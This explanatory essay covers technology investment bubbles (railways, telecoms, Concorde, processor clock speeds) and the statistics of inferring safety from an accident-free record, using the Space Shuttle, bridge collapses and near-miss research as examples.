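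Investors paid for their shares in instalments as building went on, so spending peaked well after the excitement did. In 1847 spending reached £44 million, or 7.3% of GDP (the value of everything the country produced), nearly as much as the national government's budget. Odlyzko writes elsewhere that there were about twice as many railway labourers that year as soldiers in the British Army. An index of railway share prices fell 64%, from 167.9 in July 1845 to 60.5 in October 1849. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares with an original price of £50. They had once traded at £120, and at the end of 1849 they were worth £20.

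Odlyzko found that construction cost about 50% more than planned, revenue came in 30–40% below forecast, and running the trains took half of revenue instead of the expected 40%. Suppose a line is expected to cost £100 and earn £7 a year after running costs, roughly the return in the official estimates. With running costs at 40% of revenue, it needs revenue of £11.67 a year. If revenue is 35% lower, the line takes in £7.58 and keeps half of that, £3.79. Since the line cost £150 to build, the return is 2.5%, less than the roughly 3% that government bonds paid.

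Investors had thought the official estimates too cautious. Together they were planning a railway network of more than 20,000 miles within about six years, and they assumed that traffic would grow to fill it. In 1845 each mile earned about £2,500. For 20,000 miles to earn as much per mile, customers would have had to pay £50 million a year, eight times what they were paying and about 9% of GDP. Nobody had GDP figures at the time, but the science writer Dionysius Lardner explained in a widely read survey in October 1846 why the industry as a whole would make low profits, and building continued anyway.

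There were many other critics, but most of them warned about a shortage of money and missed the risk of poor returns. *The Times* asked where all the money would come from, and many sceptics feared that so much construction would leave the rest of the economy short of funds. They generally agreed that the lines would be profitable once they opened.

Recent experience was misleading, too. Share prices had also collapsed after a smaller mania in the 1830s, and around 1841 railway newspapers printed many letters asking whether railways could be profitable. Dividends improved within a few years, and in *This time is different* (2010) Odlyzko describes that mania as wildly speculative but profitable. Investors who remembered that recovery had some reason to hold on to their shares in 1847.

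Companies kept building after the crash because an unfinished line earned nothing. Parliament approved 9,768 miles of railway from 1844 to 1848, and by 1852 the network had grown by 5,292 miles, a little over half the approved length.

| Year | Miles open | Revenue (£ million) | Revenue per mile (£) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | 2,441 | 6.1 | 2,499 |
| 1848 | 5,345 | 9.8 | 1,833 |
| 1850 | 6,621 | 12.7 | 1,918 |
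| 1855 | 8,280 | 20.5 | 2,476 |
| 1860 | 10,433 | 26.4 | 2,530 |

Railway revenue more than quadrupled between 1845 and 1860, but so did the length of track, so revenue per mile hardly rose. In 1855 *The Economist* called the railways an honour to the age but "commercially … great failures". Many people also thought, with good reason, that the network was wasteful. Odlyzko (2016) doubts that central planning would have done better, because very few people at the time had correct ideas about economic growth.

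### The telecommunications crash

In the late 1990s telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre, the glass thread that carries data as pulses of light, than their customers could use. The new long-distance networks in the United States cost on the order of $100 billion. European mobile operators spent a similar amount at government auctions on radio frequencies for a new generation of phones. (Relative to the size of the economy, Odlyzko reckons, the Railway Mania was still more than ten times larger.)

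The companies and their investors believed that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months. In *Internet growth myths*, a set of slides, Odlyzko traces the claim to sources as respectable as *Business Week* and a book by Reed Hundt, a former head of the US telecommunications regulator. He never found hard data to support it. In *Internet growth*, he put the actual rate at about one doubling a year.

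Traffic that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year. At the true rate of one doubling a year, a company that built for 16-fold growth would have eight times the capacity it needed after one year, and traffic would take three more years to fill it. After two years of building at the higher rate, the company would have 64 times the capacity it needed, enough for another six years of growth.

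Simple arithmetic would have exposed the error. CAIDA, an internet measurement group in California, calculated that doubling every 90 days for six years would multiply traffic by 16 million. Even with 500 million users, each would have had to download 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. At the time, most users were online by modem for about an hour a day and averaged perhaps 5,000 bits per second while connected, so their daily traffic was roughly 7,000 times less.

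The claim may have been true for a few months in 1995 and 1996. But the publicly funded network that had supplied traffic statistics closed in 1995, and the private companies that took over didn't publish their figures, so outsiders couldn't easily check it.

A company could get the growth rate right and still fail. In a message to the mailing list of NANOG, an association of North American network operators, Odlyzko described an undersea-cable business that had correctly planned for traffic to double every year. It assumed that competitors would struggle to get the special fibre, ships and permits. Competitors obtained them anyway, many because they believed the myth, and the extra cables ruined the company.

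The Nasdaq, a share index weighted towards technology companies, peaked at 5,132 on 10 March 2000. By 23 September 2002 it had fallen by 77%, to 1,185, according to *Bubbles and Crashes*, by the business scholars Goldfarb and Kirsch. Adjusted for inflation, it did not regain its peak until January 2018. (When AI shares fell in 2026, investors compared the fall with 2000.) Many telecommunications companies had borrowed money to build networks and could not repay it. Global Crossing, which had spent billions of dollars on undersea and long-distance cables, went bankrupt in January 2002, and a Singaporean company later bought control of it for $250 million. WorldCom went bankrupt that July, after admitting to a huge accounting fraud, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in US history.

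The cables still worked, and internet traffic kept roughly doubling each year in 2001 and 2002, then grew by about half each year. Engineers had also learned to send many colours of light down the same fibre, each carrying its own stream of data, which added to the glut. New owners who had paid very little for the networks could charge low prices, which helped companies that sent a lot of data, such as the video sites that appeared around 2005.

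### Supersonic passenger flight

In the 1960s many people in aviation expected supersonic airliners to take over long-distance travel. Britain and France agreed to build Concorde in 1962, and the United States began its own programme the next year. Boeing won the American contract with a design for an airliner carrying more than 250 passengers at 2.7 times the speed of sound. By the end of the decade 26 airlines had reserved 122 of the Boeing aircraft.

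Fuel was a basic difficulty for Concorde, which burned about as much between London and New York as a Boeing 747 did, with a quarter of the passengers. In level flight, an aircraft's wings have to produce lift equal to its weight, and its engines have to overcome the drag that comes with that lift. At cruising speed, Concorde got about 7 units of lift for each unit of drag, compared with about 17 for the 747. So for every 100 tonnes of aircraft, Concorde's engines had to push with a force of about 14 tonnes and the 747's with about 6. The energy this takes is force times distance, so flying the same route faster doesn't reduce it. Concorde's engines were very efficient at high speed, which made up for part of the difference.

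Noise was an even harder problem. An aircraft flying faster than sound outruns the pressure waves it makes, and they pile up into a shock wave that trails behind it like the wake of a boat. People all along the route hear a bang as the shock wave passes. In 1964 the US government used military jets to make 1,253 of these booms over Oklahoma City in about six months. By the end, roughly a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with them. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land, which left mainly ocean routes.

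The American aircraft was also getting heavier and more expensive. Boeing had planned wings that would swing back for high speed, but gave them up because the mechanism was too heavy. The government was paying most of the development costs, and opponents asked why taxpayers should buy faster trips for the well-off. Some scientists worried about the exhaust's effect on the upper atmosphere. Congress ended the funding in March 1971, after the government had spent close to $1 billion and before Boeing had finished a prototype.

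Britain and France carried on with Concorde, partly because their treaty made it difficult for either to leave. The development cost rose from an estimate of around £150 million to more than £1 billion, partly because of inflation. Airlines had taken options on more than 70 aircraft, but Pan American and TWA dropped theirs in January 1973, and later that year the oil crisis began to push up the price of fuel. Only British Airways and Air France bought any, and 14 aircraft entered service. The Soviet Union's supersonic airliner made just 55 scheduled passenger flights.

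Concorde flew passengers from January 1976 and took about three and a half hours to cross the Atlantic. British Airways was eventually able to make an operating profit on it because the British and French governments had written off the development costs. In July 2000 an Air France Concorde taking off from Paris ran over a strip of metal that had fallen from another aircraft. A tyre burst, a piece hit the wing and ruptured a fuel tank, and the fuel caught fire. The crash killed all 109 people on board and four on the ground. Engineers strengthened the tyres and lined the tanks, and flights resumed in November 2001, but by then business travel had slumped. Both airlines retired the aircraft in 2003.

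The accident mattered much less to Concorde's fate than the Comet crashes did to de Havilland's. Before the accident, nobody had ordered a Concorde for more than twenty years, and no manufacturer was producing a successor. Today's airliners cruise at about the speed of the Boeing 707 of 1958. But larger aircraft and better engines made flying much cheaper, and the number of air passengers worldwide grew about fivefold between 1970 and 2000. Measuring aviation's progress by speed would show a stall of more than sixty years, though most passengers probably cared more about fares.

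### Why processors stopped getting faster clocks

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it performs per second. Intel's fastest processor ran at 66 million steps per second (66 megahertz) in early 1993 and at 3.8 billion (3.8 gigahertz) in late 2004. Dennard scaling, a rule that Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM published in 1974, made this increase possible.

A transistor is an electrical switch. Turning it on and off once charges and discharges a small capacitance C (a measure of how much charge it holds at a given voltage) at a voltage V, and this uses energy CV². If the transistor does this f times a second, its power is

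P = CV²f

Now suppose that engineers divide all of the transistor's dimensions by a factor k.

1. Capacitance is proportional to the transistor's area divided by the thickness of its insulating layer. The area shrinks by k² and the thickness by k, so C becomes C/k.
2. Engineers also lower the voltage to V/k, which keeps the electric field inside the smaller transistor the same.
3. The smaller transistor switches k times faster, so f can rise to kf.

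The new power is (C/k) × (V/k)² × kf, which is CV²f/k². Each transistor therefore uses 1/k² as much power, but k² times as many fit on the same area, so the power per unit area stays the same. With k = 1.4, a new generation of chips had twice as many transistors, ran 40% faster and got no hotter.

The weak point was the supply voltage, which had fallen from 5 volts to a little over 1 by the early 2000s and could hardly fall any further. A transistor turns off when the voltage controlling it is below a certain threshold, and it switches slowly unless the supply voltage is well above that threshold, so the two have to fall together. But a little current leaks through even when the transistor is off, and lowering the threshold by about a tenth of a volt makes the leakage roughly ten times worse.

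If V stays fixed while everything else changes as before, the power per transistor is (C/k) × V² × kf, which equals the original CV²f. With k² times as many transistors per unit area, the heat per unit area doubles in each generation when k is 1.4. Even if engineers leave the clock speed alone, it rises by 40%. In October 2004 Intel cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz version of its main desktop processor. Clock speeds had risen almost 60-fold in under twelve years. Desktop processors ran at about 4 gigahertz in 2016, by which time the earlier growth rate would have taken them past 200.

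Transistors kept shrinking, though, and designers used the extra room to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. Intel and AMD both began selling dual-core desktop processors in 2005. Two slower cores can be more efficient than one fast core because a slower chip can also run at a lower voltage. By the same formula, power then falls roughly with the cube of the clock speed, as long as there is room to lower the voltage. Cutting the clock speed by 20% nearly halves the power (0.8³ is 0.51), so two cores at 80% speed use about as much power as one at full speed and can do up to 1.6 times as much work.

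A program runs faster on several cores only if someone divides its work between them. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster. Programmers were used to their software speeding up whenever customers bought new computers, but for many programs that largely stopped.

Graphics processors went much further in the same direction, because a computer can calculate the colours of different parts of an image separately. Nvidia's GeForce 8800 GTX of 2006 had 128 simple processing units that ran at 1.35 gigahertz and could do about 0.35 trillion arithmetic operations per second. The fastest version of its H100, from 2022, had 16,896 units and could do 67 trillion operations of the same kind per second. This is more than 190 times as many, and higher clock speed contributed a factor of less than 1.5. The H100 also draws over four times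 as much power, so heat is still a problem.

Training a neural network is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, which is easy to split up, so AI gained more from this change than most software did. A forecaster who extended the trend in clock speeds from 2004 would have been wrong by a factor of about fifty within twelve years. Extending the trend in total calculations per chip would have been far more accurate, even though both trends depended on the same shrinking transistors.

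### Perez's surges

The railway and telecommunications crashes look alike, and in *Technological roots and structural implications of the double bubble* (2009) the economist Carlota Perez argues that this is because market economies absorb each technological revolution in the same sequence. During the "installation" period, which lasts two or three decades, investors move their money out of older industries that have run out of opportunities and into new ones. Early successes attract more money than good projects can use. People begin to buy shares because they expect the price to rise, not for the dividends, and eventually prices collapse. Governments then set new rules for finance, and companies that make things regain control of investment from people who trade shares. In the "deployment" period that follows, growth is steadier and the technology spreads through the whole economy.

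| Start | Technologies | Crash | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1771 | Mechanised industry, canals | 1793 | 22 |
| 1829 | Steam, railways | 1847 | 18 |
| 1875 | Steel, heavy engineering | 1890–93 | 15–18 |
| 1908 | Cars, oil, mass production | 1929 | 21 |
| 1971 | Computers, telecommunications | 2000 and 2007–08 | 29–37 |

Perez's theory explains why the track and cables were so useful after the crash, which greed alone does not. It also explains why clever people fall for these booms. She points out that the engineering usually works reliably by the time of the crash, so investors are right to trust the technology, but they mistakenly think the market is equally certain.

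But five cases are few, and Perez chose the dates after the fact. Two of the five don't fit the pattern of one technology crash per surge. The third had several crises, in Argentina, Australia and elsewhere, and the fifth had a "double bubble" whose second half was based on easy credit. The delay between a crash and the good times that should follow it also varies. After 1929, the good times didn't arrive until the Second World War was over. Britain's railways fit less neatly than the table suggests, because investors rushed in again during what should have been the calm period. *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) estimates that this little-known episode added about as much track as the famous mania of the 1840s, with the help of opaque accounting and new kinds of financing.

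The theory's implications for AI depend on whether AI belongs to an existing surge or began its own. Perez argues in *What Is AI's Place in History?* (2024) that AI is part of the computer revolution that began in 1971, much as plastics were part of the age of mass production. In that case the surge's big crash has already happened and its golden age is overdue, a delay Perez blames on politics. If AI instead began its own surge in 2012, when deep learning took over, the intervals in the table would put its crash anywhere between 2027 and 2049. The theory gives no clear way to choose between these two readings, so it offers little help with dates.

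### The hype cycle

The research and consulting company Gartner publishes a better-known curve, the "hype cycle". Expectations for a new technology rise rapidly to a peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment" and gradually recover, until the technology reaches a plateau of productive use. Gartner says that this often takes between three and five years, but AI's slump after the 1980s lasted far longer. Gartner also says that some innovations "fall off along the way", so a technology's failure doesn't count against the curve.

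Tests of the hype cycle have given mixed results. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the pattern in Gartner's own technology databases and reported "incongruences", but thought the idea of a peak, disappointment and recovery might still be worth keeping as part of other models of how technologies develop. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a study by Kaivo-Oja in which most of 151 emerging technologies went through all five stages before wide acceptance. Positions on Gartner's charts are weak evidence either way, because its analysts place each technology on a predetermined curve.

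The critic David Gerard objects that the cycle did not come from empirical research. He traces it to a short magazine article by Howard Fosdick, who admitted that he had not quantified his observation. Gerard also notes that promoters of a failing technology like to cite the cycle, pointing to the trough and saying that recovery comes next.

### Innovations that had no bubble

A general flaw in that argument is that people mostly remember the technologies that recovered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 new technologies attract excited investors. Fifty of them crash, and of those, 20 recover and 30 disappear. Another 20 grow steadily without a crash, and the last 30 fade away without anyone writing about them. Somebody who looks only at technologies still in use will find that all 20 that crashed also recovered, and may conclude that crashed technologies usually recover, when only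 20 of the 50 did. Somebody who collects only famous disasters will make the opposite mistake and miss the 20 technologies that grew without a crash.

Britain had at least three great railway investment booms in four decades, and most histories dwell on the one in the 1840s, which ruined the most people. The boom of the 1830s was about half as large and was profitable, but Odlyzko says that writers seldom mention it. An estimate of the danger of railway booms based on the 1840s alone would be too high.

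Goldfarb and Kirsch tried to avoid this problem by starting from a list of innovations instead of a list of crashes. They compare the problem to studying the diets of champion racehorses. Learning that all the champions ate oats is no use until you check what the losers ate. They took 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, identified which had a boom and bust in share prices, and looked for differences. Then they tested their conclusions on 30 more recent technologies, including the internet and keyhole surgery.

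They concluded that four things make a bubble more likely:

- **Uncertainty** about how anyone will make money from the technology. In the early 1920s nobody knew whether radio profits would come from broadcasting or from selling sets.
- **"Pure plays"**, companies whose fortunes depend almost entirely on the technology and whose shares the public can buy.
- **A story** that gets many investors to expect the same thing. Charles Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic in 1927 had this effect, and 127 aviation companies sold shares to the public in the wave that followed.
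- **Inexperienced investors** with easy access to the market.

Lasers and polyester had no bubble, and Goldfarb and Kirsch found no event or popular story that drew investors to either. Radio had all four ingredients. Goldfarb and Kirsch recount that a share in the Radio Corporation of America cost $43 in January 1926, $568 in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. Allowing for dividends, the share price did not return to its peak until the 1960s, when the company earned most of its money from television.

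Their most persuasive comparison is between Cleveland, Ohio, and London, where companies used the same electric lighting system. The inventor Charles Brush lit a square in Cleveland with arc lamps in 1879. His company and its local rivals raised money privately from wealthy businesspeople, who mostly kept their shares, and there was no bubble. In London, small investors could easily buy shares in companies that used Brush's system, and they had up to two weeks to pay. A bubble in electric company shares grew there in the spring of 1882, and in mid-May the main Brush company lost £600,000 of its value in three days. Since the lamps were the same, the difference probably came from the rules of the stock market. Goldfarb and Kirsch think the aftermath, including a restrictive law, helped hold back electric lighting in London into the 1890s, when Paris and New York already had it. So this crash,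 unlike the railway one, seems to have slowed the technology.

The larger comparison is weakened by its definition of a bubble. Goldfarb and Kirsch call a boom and bust a bubble only if it had a recognisable story and drew in many inexperienced investors, so two of their four causes are partly built into the definition. Some cases are also hard to classify. The Bell telephone company struggled to sell its shares at $50 in 1879, but within months, after settling a dispute with its main rival, it sold the last of them at $600. The rise could have been a mania or a sensible response to good news, and the surviving sources don't show which.

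The 58 innovations also come from research on which technologies mattered to the economy, so technologies that attracted many investors and then failed are less likely to be included. The sample is therefore better suited to studying which successful innovations had bubbles than to estimating how many bubbles ended in failure.

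## What a record without a crisis shows, in arguments since 1912

The zeppelin airlines had never lost a paying passenger before the Hindenburg burned, and NASA had flown the Space Shuttle 24 times without a fatal accident before Challenger broke up in January 1986. Many people took those clean records as a sign of safety. They reasoned roughly like this:

1. The system has run for some time without a serious crisis.
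2. If the risk were high, a crisis would probably have happened by now.
3. So the risk has been low.
4. The system, and the way people run it, will stay much the same.
5. So the risk will stay low.

Inferring safety from a record without a crisis can fail in three ways. The system may have had too few chances to fail, so a clean record was likely even if the risk was high. It may grow or move into new conditions, so its past is a poor guide. Or people may take less care because it has succeeded. More trials would solve the first problem, but they don't help with a system that keeps changing, and they may make complacency worse.

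### Russell's chicken

Bertrand Russell gave a counterexample in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). A man feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. Russell remarked that the chicken would have benefited from a subtler idea of how regular nature is.

Russell was asking whether past experience gives any reason at all for beliefs about the future, such as the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow. He wasn't writing about risk. David Hume had argued in the eighteenth century that it gives none, because every argument from the past to the future already assumes that the two are alike. Philosophers still disagree about whether anyone can answer him (*The Problem of Induction*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). But Hume's doubt applies to the sunrise as much as to a bank, so it is no reason to worry about the bank in particular.

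Russell concluded, in the chapter *On Induction*, that the more often two things have occurred together, the more probable it is that they will do so next time, though repetition never makes this certain. He added that the probability depends on what else a person knows. Someone who has seen a great many white swans can reasonably think that all swans are white, but should be less confident after learning that colour varies a lot within many animal species. Similarly, a chicken that knew why people keep chickens could have drawn a different conclusion from the same number of feedings.

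### Minsky on debt, Perrow on complex machines

The economist Hyman Minsky, who developed his theory mainly in the 1970s and 1980s, argued that a long calm in finance helps cause the crisis. His short summary, *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (1992), sorts borrowers by how they pay their debts. Suppose three companies each owe $100 million at 5% interest. This year, each must pay $5 million in interest and repay $10 million of the loan.

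| Type of borrower | Yearly income | What the company can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | $16 million | The interest and the repayment |
| Speculative | $8 million | The interest, but it needs a new loan to make the repayment |
| Ponzi | $3 million | Not even the interest, so it has to sell assets or go deeper into debt |

(Charles Ponzi was a swindler who paid earlier investors with money from later ones.) Now suppose interest rates rise to 9%. The hedge company needs no new loans, so it can keep its old rate. Once the speculative company has replaced its loans, it owes $9 million a year in interest but earns only $8 million. It has become a Ponzi borrower, although its business hasn't changed. If many companies in this position have to sell assets at the same time, prices may collapse.

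Minsky claimed that over a long period of prosperity an economy drifts from mostly hedge borrowing towards speculative and Ponzi borrowing. The usual explanation is that lenders who have seen few defaults accept thinner safety margins. Twenty years without a financial crisis could mean that the economy is safer than people had feared, or that borrowers have used up the margin that kept it safe. Comparing companies' incomes with the payments they owe might show which is true, but counting defaults won't. Minsky did not say how long the drift takes. He also thought that government intervention had made a collapse like that of 1929–33 much less likely, though perhaps with more inflation as a result.

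The sociologist Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of his study of Three Mile Island. He argued that serious accidents are unavoidable, and in that sense normal, in systems where the parts interact in ways operators can't foresee or observe and trouble spreads too fast for anyone to step in. In such systems, several faults that would each be harmless alone can combine into a disaster.

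A clean record is weak evidence about such a system, partly because faults can combine in so many ways. A machine with 50 parts has 1,225 possible pairs of parts and 19,600 groups of three. One with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Engineers can test every part thousands of times and still have seen very few of the combinations of faults. Safety devices are parts too, so adding one creates more combinations.

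Perrow's critics pointed to organisations that run dangerous, complicated systems almost without accidents. Researchers at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and attributed much of their safety to constant training and to people checking each other's work. Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because when a complex system has no accident, a supporter can always reply that it hasn't run for long enough. He predicted in a chapter title that there would be more Three Mile Islands "soon". Chernobyl came two years later, but its reactor was a very different type, and no American plant has had a comparable accident since Three Mile Island.

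### What 24 Shuttle flights could show

Challenger broke up 73 seconds into the Shuttle's 25th flight, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid-fuel booster rockets. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated, and he wrote *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

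How much support did 24 flights without a loss give the managers? Suppose every flight has the same chance *p* of ending in a loss. The chance of *n* flights in a row without a loss is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians usually look for the value of *p* that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)²⁴ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

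After 24 safe flights, the 95% upper limit on NASA's long-run loss rate was almost 12%. At that rate, NASA would still have had a one in twenty chance of completing all 24 safely.

Taking natural logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so *p* is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand recommended this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, advised surgeons to remember it when they read of a complication rate of zero. If a surgeon has done 100 operations without a death, the upper limit on the death rate is still about 3%. The paper recommends the rule for more than 30 cases. For 24 it gives 12.5%, slightly above the exact answer.

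By the same rule, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss, or more than 800 years of daily launches, to show with 95% confidence that the risk was below 1 in 100,000.

People can go badly wrong by treating an upper limit as a best estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects that the pessimism in such limits builds up when people combine several of them. Suppose engineers test each of ten parts 300 times and none of them fails. The 95% upper limit on each part's risk of failure per test is 1%, and adding the ten limits gives 10% for the whole machine. But if the ten risks added up to 10%, the chance of no failures in all 3,000 tests would be about one in ten trillion. The 95% limit on the combined risk is only 1%, the same as for a single part.

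For a best estimate, many forecasters use Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It starts from the assumption that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. It then averages those values, giving more weight to the ones that make the record more probable:

average p = ∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

After 24 flights without a loss, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 26 chance of losing the next one. The rule in effect adds two imaginary flights to the record, one of them a loss, and that loss matters a lot when there are only 24 real flights. The Jeffreys prior, another standard starting point, in effect adds half a loss and half a success, and gives 1 in 50. Forecasters who apply Laplace's rule to AI winters face the same difficulty, because with a short record the estimate depends heavily on the starting point.

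*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that supposedly neutral assumptions can conflict in this way, and recommends starting from what people know. For the Shuttle, a safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets had failed. Many of those rockets were new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature ones, and that slightly better than 1 in 100 might be possible with special care. A Shuttle had two boosters, and 1 in 100 for each makes about 1 in 50 for the pair. If a forecaster had treated this as equivalent to 50 earlier flights with one loss, adding the 24 clean flights would have given one loss in 74.

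The 24 flights also did little to settle the dispute between the engineers and the managers. If the risk is 1 in 100, as the engineers thought, the chance of 24 clean flights is 0.99²⁴, or about 79%. If it is 1 in 100,000, as the managers thought, the chance is 99.98%. The clean record is only about 1.27 times as likely under the managers' figure, so someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should have moved from 50% to 56% in favour of the managers. The loss of Challenger was much stronger evidence, because a loss on any one flight is a thousand times as likely at 1 in 100 as at 1 in 100,000. After the accident, the same person should have favoured the engineers by almost 800 to 1.

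By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had flown 135 Shuttle missions and lost two, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. That is about 1 in 68, with a 95% range from roughly 1 in 550 to 1 in 19. If the managers had been right, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million. (The forecaster's 1 in 74 was close partly by luck, since the boosters did not cause the loss of Columbia.)

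Even the engineers may have been too optimistic about the early flights. In a 2011 review, NASA analysts put the risk at around 1 in 10 per flight at the time of Challenger and 1 in 90 by the end of the programme. With a risk of 1 in 10, NASA would have had only an 8% chance of flying 24 times without a loss, so those flights may have been lucky.

### Bridges that went beyond earlier designs

The Shuttle calculation assumes that every flight carries the same risk. Bridge engineers often cannot make a similar assumption, because the bridges that have stood safely may be shorter or heavier than the one they are about to build. In his 1977 thesis, Paul Sibly studied failures that occurred when engineers stretched an existing design to fit a new situation. Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle* reports that Sibly and his supervisor, Alastair Walker, examined 143 accidents and found weaknesses in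 well-established types of bridge. *Discover* magazine lists the five major collapses in their pattern.

| Year | Bridge | What was different or overlooked |
|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, England | A longer span than earlier bridges of its kind, and extra stone on the track |
| 1879 | Tay, Scotland | Almost no allowance for the force of the wind |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | A lengthened span, without a timely recalculation of its weight |
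| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, United States | An unusually narrow and shallow deck |
| 1970 | West Gate, Australia | Thin steel plates that buckled during construction |

The collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge shows how a good record can stop being relevant. Its stiffening girders were 8 feet deep over a main span of 2,800 feet, a ratio of 1 to 350. On the Golden Gate Bridge, which had opened three years earlier, the ratio was 1 to 168. Engineers had allowed for wind pushing the deck sideways, but they hadn't realised that such a flexible deck could start to twist in a moderate wind and keep twisting until it broke. The large suspension bridges of the previous decades had mostly withstood the wind, but most of them had stiffer or much heavier decks.

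The engineer Henry Petroski drew on Sibly and Walker's work in several articles, including *Past and Future Failures* (American Scientist, 2004). In his account, engineers are careful with a new type of bridge at first. As bridges of that type succeed, engineers build longer or lighter ones and forget why their predecessors were cautious, until one collapses. The gaps between the five collapses are 32, 28, 33 and 30 years, about the length of an engineer's career, so the people who remember one collapse may have retired before the next.

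This striking regularity rests on five collapses picked from a much larger number of accidents. Alaska's Geophysical Institute reported that Petroski used it to forecast the catastrophic failure, around 2000, of a major cable-stayed bridge, in which straight cables run from the towers to the deck. None did fail. But in June 2000 the Millennium Bridge, a new footbridge in London, swayed so much under its first crowds that it closed within days. According to the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC 2006), the designers had assumed that pedestrians load a bridge only vertically, but each step also pushes slightly sideways. Petroski counted this as the latest case. After a road bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, he told Discover that it "might still be in the range".

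The Minneapolis bridge was a 40-year-old steel truss with undersized connecting plates, not a new cable-stayed design. A forecast that the failure of either kind of bridge could satisfy is too loose to be much use. Petroski's explanation of why bridges fail is more convincing than the date he predicted, because engineers can check the explanation before a bridge fails by comparing its proposed span and slenderness with those of bridges that have lasted.

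### O-rings and near misses

Each joint in the Shuttle's boosters had two O-rings, thin rubber seals meant to keep the hot gas in. On several early flights the gas burned into a ring or leaked past it. The design allowed for neither, but the flights ended safely, and NASA kept flying. On one flight the gas burned through a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when it was cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three".

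Feynman thought this got the idea of a safety factor backwards. Engineers make a bridge stronger than it needs to be in case of unexpected loads or flawed materials. If an ordinary load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the design has failed, even if the bridge is still standing. "Erosion was a clue that something was wrong", he wrote. NASA's formula for predicting the erosion was a curve fitted to data, and some of the data points were twice as high as the curve. Nobody understood the process well enough to rule out damage three times as bad on the next flight.

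The damaged rings were more informative than the clean record. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry, compared the damage with the temperature of the joints at launch. All four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below had O-ring damage, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. (Choosing the dividing line after seeing the data makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.) Challenger took off on a morning close to freezing. The night before, engineers at the booster manufacturer had argued against launching in the cold, but the temperature comparison they discussed left out the flights without damage, which made the pattern hard to see.

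Feynman found the same gradual loosening of standards in the Shuttle's main engines. Under the original rule, an engine could run for half as long as two test engines had each run without failing. After turbine blades cracked at the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, the limit for the blades became 1,375 seconds, with no margin. Some people then argued that a crack was not a failure unless the blade broke completely, a definition under which no engine had ever failed.

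Feynman put much of the blame on managers, who he thought exaggerated the Shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy". In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), however, the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that engineers as well as managers had approved the earlier flights, and that they had generally followed the rules. Each time the damage was a little worse than before, they analysed it, found a reason to accept it and treated the new level as normal. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". If she is right, replacing a few reckless people would not have prevented the accident. She later saw the same pattern in the loss of Columbia. Insulating foam had regularly struck Shuttles during launch without causing a disaster, until a piece made a hole in Columbia's wing.

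Vaughan started from a disaster and worked backwards, so her study can't show how often relaxed standards lead to disaster. Every complicated machine departs from its design in some ways, and many of these departures are harmless. Researchers can at least use experiments to test whether lucky escapes make people less careful.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a fictional manager of an unmanned space mission who had cut corners under time pressure. In one version the mission succeeded, in another only luck kept a flaw from ruining it, and in a third it failed. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both much higher than the one who failed, although all three had made the same decisions.

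In a second set of experiments, people controlled a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive through a dust storm that might wreck its wheels. Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same briefing on the risk of failure, but added a paragraph to one group's briefing about rovers that had come through earlier storms unharmed. That group was more willing to drive. In one version, which Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen described in a 2011 *Harvard Business Review* article, a severe storm had a 40% chance of destroying the wheels. Three quarters of the people who knew about the lucky escapes chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

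Some change of mind was reasonable, because the extra paragraph was real evidence. For example, if each storm had a 40% chance of causing failure, earlier rovers would have had only a 22% chance of surviving three, so their survival would be a reason to wonder whether 40% is too high. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether people had simply revised the odds, but concluded that they felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability.

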